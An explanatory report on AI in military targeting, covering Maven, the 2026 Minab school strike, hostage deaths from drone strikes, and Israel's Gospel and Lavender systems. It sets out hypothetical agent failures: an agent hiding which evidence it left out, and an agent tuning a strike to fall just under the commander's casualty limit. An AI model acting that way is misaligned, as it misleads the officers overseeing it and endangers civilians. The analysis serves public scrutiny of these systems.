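# AI agents in military targeting abroad and the risk to the deploying country's own citizens

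## What AI agents do in military targeting and which citizens they put at risk

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and checking afterwards what the weapon did. Staff officers have used computers for parts of this work for decades. In the past ten years, armed forces have added machine-learning systems that pick out vehicles and buildings in drone video. More recently, they have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to process intelligence reports and draft plans. The newest addition is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing its next action with little or no human instruction in between.

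The people most at risk from a targeting mistake are those who live where the bombs land. A mistake can also kill the deploying country's own citizens, such as soldiers a few hundred metres from the target, a hostage in the next building, or the crew of an aircraft flying home through their own side's air defences. "Own citizens" here means all nationals of the deploying country, military or civilian, at home or abroad. How an AI system could cause their deaths depends a good deal on where in the targeting process it is used and how much it has done before a person looks at the result.

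### The targeting cycle, from objective to assessment

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which run from the commander's objectives to damage assessment and then repeat. Officers call this sequence the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. Fixed targets such as bridges and headquarters can go through it months ahead. Other targets turn up during the fighting, and the staff then have only hours or minutes. For example, they might suspect that a truck beside a farm building, with something long under a tarpaulin, is a missile launcher within range of a port that friendly ships use.

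US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, the best-documented software for this work, to combine intelligence, rank targets and coordinate operations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a detailed account of it, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, based on Pentagon demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

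In the first phase the commander sets the objective, which here is to stop missile attacks on the port. People still do this, using maps and perhaps a machine-written draft. An agent would break the objective into tasks, such as finding the launchers, the fuel trucks and the depot where the crews sleep. Choosing these tasks is already a significant decision, because each one adds a class of things that somebody may later bomb.

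Target development comes next, and most of today's software is used here. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video, and the truck appears on an analyst's screen inside a yellow box. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. In 2024 the system at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 data sources, by a count the CSIS analysts cite. An agent would continue without waiting for the analyst. It could request a radar image, pull intercepted calls from the area, look the farm up in a database of known sites and write the case for a strike. The analyst would then receive a finished file instead of a raw picture. That saves hours, but the agent has chosen which evidence to collect, and a reader of the file cannot easily see what it left out. Old records are especially hazardous because a building's use can change while its database entry stays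 the same. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, drew public attention to how forces verify a building.

The third phase matches a weapon to the target. Maven already has an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other strike assets, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An agent could also estimate each option's collateral casualties, meaning the people an attack kills or injures who were not its target. It could then vary the weapon, the angle and the hour until the estimate fell below the commander's limit. Such a search tends to end just under the limit, so if the population figure for the farm is too low, the strike could cause more casualties than the commander allowed.

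In the fourth phase, the commander decides, usually with intelligence officers and a lawyer at hand. The agent influences this decision only indirectly, through the options on the screen and the speed at which new ones arrive. A tidy file that ends with a ranked list encourages what psychologists call automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In the fifth phase, the staff plan and carry out the attack. Maven users can order a strike from the same interface in which they found the target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems. An agent could write the orders, route the aircraft, warn nearby units and revise all of these plans if the truck drives away. Revision is the delicate part because a person or a system has to confirm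 that the truck now on the road is the one the commander approved.

The last step in the targeting cycle is assessment, in which analysts watch the video and judge whether the strike worked. An agent would do the first pass and either mark the launcher destroyed or put it back on the target list, possibly while neighbours are pulling people out of the farmhouse. If the system records a burnt-out irrigation truck as a destroyed launcher, the error persists because that record becomes evidence about what launchers look like and where the enemy hides them.

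### Decision-support system, agent, autonomous weapon

News reports often confuse these three, but the launcher example shows how they differ. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or plans to a person, who decides. In the example, it marks the truck and suggests an aircraft, and an officer approves or rejects the strike on that particular truck.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A commander might release an armed drone over a stretch of countryside with a stored description of launchers. If the drone's camera matches a truck beside a farm to that description, the drone dives at it. The commander chose the area and the type of target, but nobody decided to attack that truck.

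An officer can give an agent an instruction such as "keep track of every launcher that can reach the port", and the software then directs sensors, queries databases and revises its list through the night. "Agent" describes how the software works, while "decision-support system" and "autonomous weapon" describe what happens at the end of the process. An agent whose last step is a recommendation is part of a decision-support system. If the same agent is permitted to release a weapon, it becomes the controlling part of an autonomous weapon. Many autonomous weapons contain no agent. For example, a drone that homes on radar signals follows one fixed rule.

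A permission setting can be the only difference between an AI system that recommends targets for people to review and one that acts on them without review. A former senior defence official made a similar point about Maven in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Until now, the platform has come up with targets and people have reviewed them, but the official worried that the military might start "doing targeting off of it". Human review can also weaken with no change to the software. An officer who approves forty recommendations an hour formally makes each decision but has little time to review it.

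### Maven and the American plans of 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to review drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). An October 1 agreement makes it available to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

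Officials now often cite figures from the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill reports that officials put the total at more than 2,000 after 96 hours, and Harper reports that Stanley told a conference it was 13,000 in 38 days. These figures average about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole campaign.

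These strike counts do not show how many targets were proposed by software, how many came from lists that analysts drew up before the war, or how long anyone spent on each one. A high rate of strikes does not prove that review was hurried, because staff can work for months on a headquarters that an aircraft hits on the first night. This argument is weaker for mobile targets such as the launcher.

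The CSIS analysts argue that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. They may be right, but their evidence covers speed and staff numbers and doesn't include a rate of wrong identifications. They cite exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If so, much of the reduction may be in clerical work that is no longer needed, but the smaller cell still has fewer total working hours in which to question a target.

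Agents have begun to appear in the platform. Palantir's documents list a tool called Maven Agent Studio. The company describes it as interactive assistants, which sounds closer to a chatbot with access to military data than to a full agent. In a March 2026 demonstration, a Palantir agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

The Pentagon intends to go well beyond this. The Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop and experiment with AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department's *Projects and Programs* page on ai.mil has the same wording.

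A later press release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is more reassuring. The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier description, because scanning and offering options belong to the early phases of the cycle, whereas execution comes after the commander's approval. Perhaps the agents' role in execution will be limited to preparing orders and routes. Even then, an agent that determines which developments a commander sees does some of the selecting.

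The rest of the strategy strongly favours speed. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how far an AI system does what its users intend. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. On a plain reading, that includes Directive 3000.09, the department's own policy on autonomous weapons. If the 30-day target brings a new model into use everywhere at once, any flaws in it will also spread everywhere at once. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one fault makes many decisions fail together.

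Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models had powered Maven's language functions, refused because it wanted to keep terms restricting Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to the CSIS analysts, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

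The other large plan of 2026 concerns the weapons themselves. In a September 30 speech quoted by MeriTalk, a technology news site, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". US combatant commands plan and run operations, while the armed services recruit people and buy equipment. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, the new command would have both kinds of powers over a portfolio of drones, AI and command-and-control systems. The Pentagon has set October 1, 2027 as the date for establishing it, according to a statement in Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026).

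Congress has to approve the command first, and that is far from certain. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something similar in its version of the annual defence policy bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). By December, support for the command in that bill looked shaky, though the Pentagon still planned to name a candidate for commander by early January (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). The start-up money is to come from a separate budget bill whose passage is in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, has said that a $350 billion defence bill of this type "is not going to happen", but suggested that a version of around $100 billion might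 pass (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*).

If the command is created, one four-star officer could oversee both armed drones and the software that directs them. The public announcements contain no plan to remove the person between the software and the drones. But keeping that person there would depend more on policy and less on different organisations owning the drones and the software.

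### The three rules that govern every strike

The law of war applies to an attack regardless of what software was used to prepare it. Three of its principles matter most here, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. The United States has never ratified the treaty but accepts the three principles as binding.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at the military targets. For the truck beside the farm, attackers must determine whether the object under the tarpaulin is a missile or an irrigation pipe.

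Proportionality applies even when the launcher is real. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no numerical threshold for this. A launcher about to fire at a crowded port justifies more risk to the farmhouse than an empty launcher with a broken axle. Software can estimate how many people are in the farmhouse, but the treaty requires the people who plan or decide upon the attack to judge whether that many is excessive.

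The third rule is precaution. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. What counts as feasible depends partly on time, so fast software could help or hurt. A staff that gets its target file in one minute instead of an hour can use the time saved to check the file or to move on to the next target.

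All three rules protect civilians of every nationality equally. The treaty defines a civilian as, roughly, anyone who is not a member of the armed forces, so an American aid worker in the farmhouse counts the same as the farmer in the proportionality judgement. (Nationality does matter for some of the older Fourth Geneva Convention's rules on detention and occupation.) The three rules exist to protect civilians, so when an army bombs its own platoon by mistake, the remedy lies mainly in military procedure and discipline.

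### Five ways a country can kill its own citizens

Friendly fire is an attack that hits the attacker's own or allied forces by mistake. Suppose the truck is an allied launcher that moved to the farm overnight and reported its position late. A vision model would correctly identify the launcher by its shape but could not tell whose it was. An agent with a live feed of friendly positions could prevent such an attack more reliably than a tired duty officer. But if the feed were out of date, the agent could repeat the error at every position that had changed since the last update.

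Citizens can also die because they are near a correctly identified target. The launcher may belong to the enemy, but a farmhouse in the target area may hold a journalist, a hostage or a dual national visiting her parents. Recognising trucks more accurately doesn't protect these people. Their safety depends on whether anyone has recorded that they are there, and records are often missing because travellers don't tell their embassy where they are and captors hide hostages. An agent that finds no record of foreigners at the farm therefore has very little evidence that none are there, though the missing record may be mistaken for confirmation.

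A country's own air defences are the third danger. Once the launcher fires, or commanders expect it to, crews guarding bases and cities have minutes or seconds to classify each object on the radar. Some of those objects are their own aircraft returning from the raid, and some may be airliners. Some air-defence systems can already engage targets automatically, so autonomous weapons are not new in this area. Strikes abroad raise the danger because they put crews on alert and put more friendly aircraft in the sky.

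Instead of striking the truck, the attacker might send malicious code into the network that gives it orders. Such code can copy itself, and hospitals and ports in the attacker's own country may run the same commercial software as the enemy's military network, so the code could spread to them. People could then be harmed because a system failed, for example if a hospital could not treat its patients, and this harm may be hard to count. If an AI agent chooses its next step while inside a network, its operators may not know in advance which machines it will reach.

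The last risk is retaliation. Even if the strike destroys the launcher, kills the crew and harms nobody else, the other government may fire on a base, an embassy or a city a week later, and the dead may include citizens who had never heard of the launcher. If the first country strikes back, the conflict escalates, growing in scale or violence as each side responds.

Of the five risks, only retaliation depends on an adversary's decision after the launch. In friendly fire, deaths near a target, air-defence mistakes and runaway code, the country's own weapon or program does the damage directly, although enemies help create the circumstances by taking a hostage, for example, or carrying out a raid that leaves a radar crew on edge. The direct deaths mostly begin with false or missing data, or with code that spread where nobody intended, and a good enough test has some chance of catching these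 problems. Retaliation can follow even a strike in which every label was correct. It is also the hardest of the five to predict, because the opponent may hold back, and its death toll has no natural limit, since a missile attack on a city endangers far more people than the few hundred aboard an airliner.

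## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and classes were under way. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

The victims were Iranian, but their deaths bear on the safety of American citizens too. The missiles hit the building that planners had targeted, which a database wrongly listed as a military facility. Anyone in a building with that label, including a visiting American, would have been in the same danger as the pupils.

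Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg's main sources are anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, so outsiders can't check the officials' account against it, and officials in a department under criticism may prefer some explanations to others. But the physical evidence supports their account on the main points. Satellite images show how the site changed, and weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, a weapon Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

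### The death toll

Published death counts range from just over 150 to 182. Iranian authorities supplied the early figures, and news outlets repeated them in different forms. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) lists 168 students and 14 teachers killed, a total of 182. OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) gives 168 as the total for pupils, teachers and other victims together. Somebody probably applied the figure of 168 to the wrong group, which alone would explain the difference of 14 between these totals.

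Nobody outside Iran could check these figures in March. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* put the toll at 168 to 180 and quoted an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who said all the numbers came from the regime. Amnesty International's investigation put it at around 175, according to Common Dreams' *Amnesty Says US Must Be Held to Account for Bombing Iran School* (2026). Attendance that morning was also uncertain. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis for Just Security, estimated that 170 to 264 students were present and at least 165 people died.

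In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab published a lower final count of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. The students were 73 boys and 47 girls, so the many reports that call it a girls' school are at best incomplete. Zand had cited a rumour of 65 dead boys as a reason to doubt the Iranian account, but the prosecutor's list removes that objection.

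Bloomberg's figures are close to the prosecutor's, with more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The two counts of children differ by three, perhaps because some of the children in the building were not enrolled there. Higher totals were still appearing as late as November 22, when 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, gave more than 170. Tehran Times' *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* gave 156 that month, and the Iranian newspaper had no reason to understate the toll. That is the best-supported number, though it comes from an Iranian official and the United States has published no count of its own.

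### How a school kept its military label

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

A barrier and a separate entrance for the school appeared in 2016, according to preliminary American findings that ARY News relayed from the New York Times. Al Jazeera's investigators, cited in New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls Elementary School in Iran*, also concluded that the school had operated separately from the base since 2016, with no access through the military checkpoints. Bloomberg concluded from commercial satellite images that the dividing walls were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground.

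At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the primary military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The remarks are not public, so it is unclear whether they identified a school or only recorded some new walls. Nobody copied them into the main database, and its entry stayed the same for almost seven more years. The error did no damage for most of that time because nobody was planning to bomb Minab.

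### From database entry to missile launch

The entry became dangerous in the last days of February, when diplomatic talks collapsed and the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners had to plan strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's naval division, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Central Command's list.

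Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other potential targets. It was among the targets recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists and check each target against the aims of the operation. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. The target then went to human reviewers, who had to assess and approve more than 1,000 candidates within days, according to The New Indian Express.

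Nobody has published how many reviewers worked on Minab or how long they spent on it. As a rough guide, if ten people had worked twelve hours a day for three days, they would have had about 22 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is enough time to open a recent satellite image, but probably not to search several separate databases for an old remark. The time pressure therefore made the error harder to catch, but not impossible.

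Washington had also largely set the deadline itself, and the building in Minab would still have been there the following week. Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that "haste can lead to errors". In remarks published in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, she contrasted forces that must respond to an attack with no time to plan with forces that rush to hit pre-planned targets in an operation they chose to launch.

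The missiles struck at about 11:15 a.m., according to Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. Accounts of the attack differ. Bloomberg's sources describe two Tomahawks, but Orenstein counted three missiles. A photo caption published by Fox News refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a preschool teacher who survived remembered two nearly simultaneous explosions. Her account comes from the news site Drop Site, quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

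The interval between the explosions matters because of the duty to call off an attack on a wrong target. Somebody watching the site might have seen children coming out of the school after the first explosion if the interval was 40 minutes, but not if it was a few seconds. The seven dead parents had come to take their children out of the school, according to a list that Mehr News attributes to the Republican congressman Thomas Massie. Their presence doesn't show how long the interval was, since the war had started that morning and parents had good reason to come before any missile hit the school.

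### What each human check could have caught

People reviewed the Minab target at several stages. According to Free Press Journal, the Pentagon's investigators examined databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs, and found that confidence in the target's military label stayed high throughout. Officials described a series of missed opportunities to correct the label.

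The intelligence analysts who maintained the database had the earliest opportunity to correct the record. They could have recorded the change of use at any time after 2016, and one analyst began to do so in 2019. This failed because the analyst's remarks and the target record were in separate systems, and no one was responsible for connecting them, or perhaps able to.

Imagery specialists could have recognised the playground in any good recent picture. But the New York Times reported that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is puzzling because the walls were up by 2017 and the painted playground was visible in 2018, so a picture from early 2019 should have shown both. Perhaps the image was older than reported, too coarse, or cropped to another part of the compound. Or perhaps the people who looked at it already believed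 the site was a base and interpreted the image that way. A newer picture would have helped in every case except the last.

The target then went to the targeteers, who turn a site into coordinates and match a weapon to it. They had reason to ask what each building was for, and should have asked about a two-storey block with its own wall, gate and football pitch. According to the early findings, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. A targeteer who assumed that information was correct would have concentrated on hitting the building accurately.

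Military lawyers might have asked how old the evidence was and whether the site belonged on a no-strike list, a register of places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack. Lawfare, a website on national security law, says keeping such lists up to date is one of the precautions the law of war requires. Nobody has said publicly what the lawyers asked about Minab. If their file identified the site as an IRGC facility with high confidence, the legal reasoning would have looked sound, because attacking a real IRGC facility is normally lawful.

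The commanders who approved the list could have moved every target with old evidence to the second or third day and lost little by waiting, at least for buildings. But their orders were to hit as much as possible before Iran responded, and nothing in the file indicated that this target was doubtful. The launch crews had even less information. A Tomahawk flies to stored coordinates from a ship or submarine that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the launch crew normally cannot see the building.

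A civilian-harm review maps the civilian surroundings of a target, estimates how many noncombatants are present and develops less dangerous ways of attacking. Central Command's team for these reviews had shrunk from ten people to one as part of cuts that Hegseth made across the Pentagon. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that no team member reviewed Minab before the strike, partly because of the lost staff and partly because the military had decided not to involve the team in planning and operations. A full team of ten might therefore not have reviewed the site either. The reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in the years after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

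It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that current and former officials think the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the preceding year. Their judgement covers many strikes, and Bloomberg calls the effect on Minab unclear. Still, this review had a better chance than the others because its staff would have started by looking for civilians. The school operated openly, and a map of local schools or a recent photograph could have been enough to identify it. The same search would protect an American in the building, since specialists would need to identify only the school, not each person inside.

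More reviewers help only if they check different things. If five people each have an even chance of catching a wrong target and work independently, all five will miss it one time in 32. But if all five rely on the same database entry, they will tend to miss it together, and the chance of failure stays close to one in two. Minab was a common-cause error of this kind, so a sixth reviewer would have helped little without checking new information.

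### The dispute over Maven

The officials cited by Bloomberg blame the old intelligence, the compressed schedule, the staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Their complaint about AI is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, in which staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound.

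A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed that its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

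These positions are compatible. The software may have worked as specified and still contributed to the deaths, because its users believed it performed a check that it didn't. Responsibility for that belief is harder to assign. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its work within a year and needed to teach people the software's limits. Palantir employees with security clearances keep the software running inside Central Command's headquarters. They were well placed to hear what users assumed about it, although nobody has reported that they did.

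No published evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express reached the same conclusion in its review of the reporting, and described an AI system used within a broader human process. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when. Just Security reported that in March officials thought it unlikely that an AI-assisted targeting system had originated the error. Their view is consistent with the later criticism, because the wrong label was older than Maven's role in the war and people can rely too much on software that did not create the original mistake.

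But human authority over the final decision does not show how the site got onto the target list. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was helping to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign. Staff told to hit the IRGC navy might well have pulled the same entry from the same database without Maven. However, they would probably have compiled the list more slowly, and someone might have looked more closely at an unfamiliar compound. Computer logs could show who or what ranked the site and whether anyone opened a recent image. Until the Pentagon publishes that information, how much Maven contributed remains a matter of judgement.

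On the available evidence, Maven served as a decision-support system in this attack, so the strike is only indirect evidence about AI agents. An agent with access to recent images might have found the playground in seconds, but it might also have accepted the IRGC label and built a more convincing case around it.

After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. It looks for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies. Adding it was sensible, and it provides roughly the check that some staff had thought they already had.

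The only evidence that the tool works comes from one anonymous source, with no figures for how many bad targets it catches or misses. It could have caught the Minab error only with access to the system that held the 2019 remarks, or to a recent image that it could interpret correctly. If it searches only the database that was wrong, it may find no inconsistency. Reviewers may also check less themselves because they have the tool, which would make its misses matter more.

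### The UN mission's findings

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran examined the strike independently of the Pentagon and reported to the Human Rights Council. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covered Minab and a strike the same day in Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

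Common Dreams reports that the mission found the school had been "the intended point of impact". This finding rules out a stray missile and corrects early accounts that American forces had been aiming at a nearby IRGC installation. It also weakens Cooper's defence in May, when he told Congress that the school was "located on an active [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base". An active base may well have been next door, which could have justified some risk to neighbouring buildings in a strike aimed at the base, but not a strike aimed at a school behind its own wall.

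The mission said that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that it was aiming at a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". That judgement is severe, because the law makes some allowance for honest and reasonable mistakes. The satellite images help explain it, since signs of a school had been visible for about eight years and would have taken little effort to check. Lawfare similarly argues that calling the strike a mistake does not excuse a force that failed to take the necessary precautions.

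White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the findings, saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In the remarks Zee News quotes, she did not address the evidence about the school. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

### The unpublished Pentagon investigation

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. On March 12, more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked Hegseth what role AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon would not answer publicly while it investigated. On March 13, Hegseth announced a formal command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised, "We'll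 get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it."

The Pentagon has not published the investigation. In July, Reuters reported new demands for its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Around the same time, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, told reporters in June that "mistakes are made" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). On July 14, he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials later told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

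In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished at least until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On November 22, 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the military had still not given the causes of the strike.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to send its final report to the committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has language with a similar aim. Even if the House wording becomes law, the report may not be made public. The Pentagon can also affect when the 30 days begin, because it decides when the report is complete. In October, an official said the investigation was still going on.

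## Citizens and hostages killed by their own country's strikes

In January 2015, a US drone strike on a compound on the border of Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two aid workers whom al-Qaida was holding there: Warren Weinstein, an American it had abducted in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian it had held since 2012. American analysts believed that al-Qaida was using the compound, and the death of one of the group's leaders there suggests they were right, unlike the database that wrongly listed the school in Minab as a military site.

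The government disclosed the deaths in April. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*, it had "no reason to believe either hostage was present". The al-Qaida leader killed in the strike, Ahmed Farouq, was also an American. Adam Gadahn, another American and a prominent member of the group, was killed in January too, probably in a separate operation. US officials told CBS News that the two operations were CIA drone strikes on January 14 and 19 (News On 6, 2015). The White House said that it had not specifically targeted Farouq or Gadahn and had no information that they were there, so by its account the United States killed three of its own citizens in one month without knowing that any of them was present.

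### Near certainty and a hidden captive

President Obama had promised in May 2013 that the United States would strike suspected terrorists only with near certainty that it would kill or injure no civilians. The White House said the January operation complied with its policies, and it may well have. Obama said hundreds of hours of surveillance had convinced officials that there were no civilians in the compound. But near certainty describes how confident officials are in their evidence, and aerial video is much better evidence about some people than about others.

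Suppose that a family lives in one of every five compounds like this one, and that al-Qaida keeps a captive in one of every fifty. (All the figures are illustrative.) Long surveillance will nearly always reveal a family, because somebody has to fetch water and the children go outside, so assume it misses one family in a hundred. Captors keep a hostage indoors, so assume it misses nine captives in ten. Seeing no family then lowers the chance that one lives there from 20 per cent to about 0.25 per cent, while seeing no captive lowers the chance that there is one only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

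An analyst could therefore honestly report 98 per cent confidence that the compound held no captive, and most officials would call that near certainty. But nearly all of this confidence comes from the rarity of captives, and almost none from the surveillance. The figure also applies to a single compound, so in fifty strikes on similar compounds, about one would hit a building with a captive inside.

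Officials had a particular reason for caution because they had little basis for ruling out Weinstein's presence at any al-Qaida compound in the region. Obama (2015) recalled in *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto* that he had directed his national security team after the abduction to do everything possible to find Weinstein, but more than three years later they still didn't know where he was.

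The strike took place two years before Project Maven began, and none of the official accounts mentions AI. An AI agent with the same video would have lacked the same evidence.

### What the Gospel and Lavender did in Gaza

Israel later faced this problem on a much larger scale. On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. The Israeli military then bombed Gaza, where its own citizens were held captive, and used software to find targets.

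One of the Israeli military's systems, Habsora (the Gospel), suggests buildings and other structures for analysts to investigate. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), its lists reportedly include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock the population. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. It also reports the military's claim that the Gospel had helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The military has not published how many of those targets came from the system.

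The most detailed account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by an Israeli-Palestinian news site based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The software learned from the records of known militants and looked for similar features in everybody else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists features that could raise a person's rating in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often.

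Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. The algorithm is trained on examples of people the military already considers militants and a large number of people whose status is undecided, with no confirmed examples of civilians. That makes it hard for the software to distinguish a militant's phone records from those of a police officer, a civil defence worker or a militant's cousin, and the officers listed all of these among its mistakes.

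Officers set the rating above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said they attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

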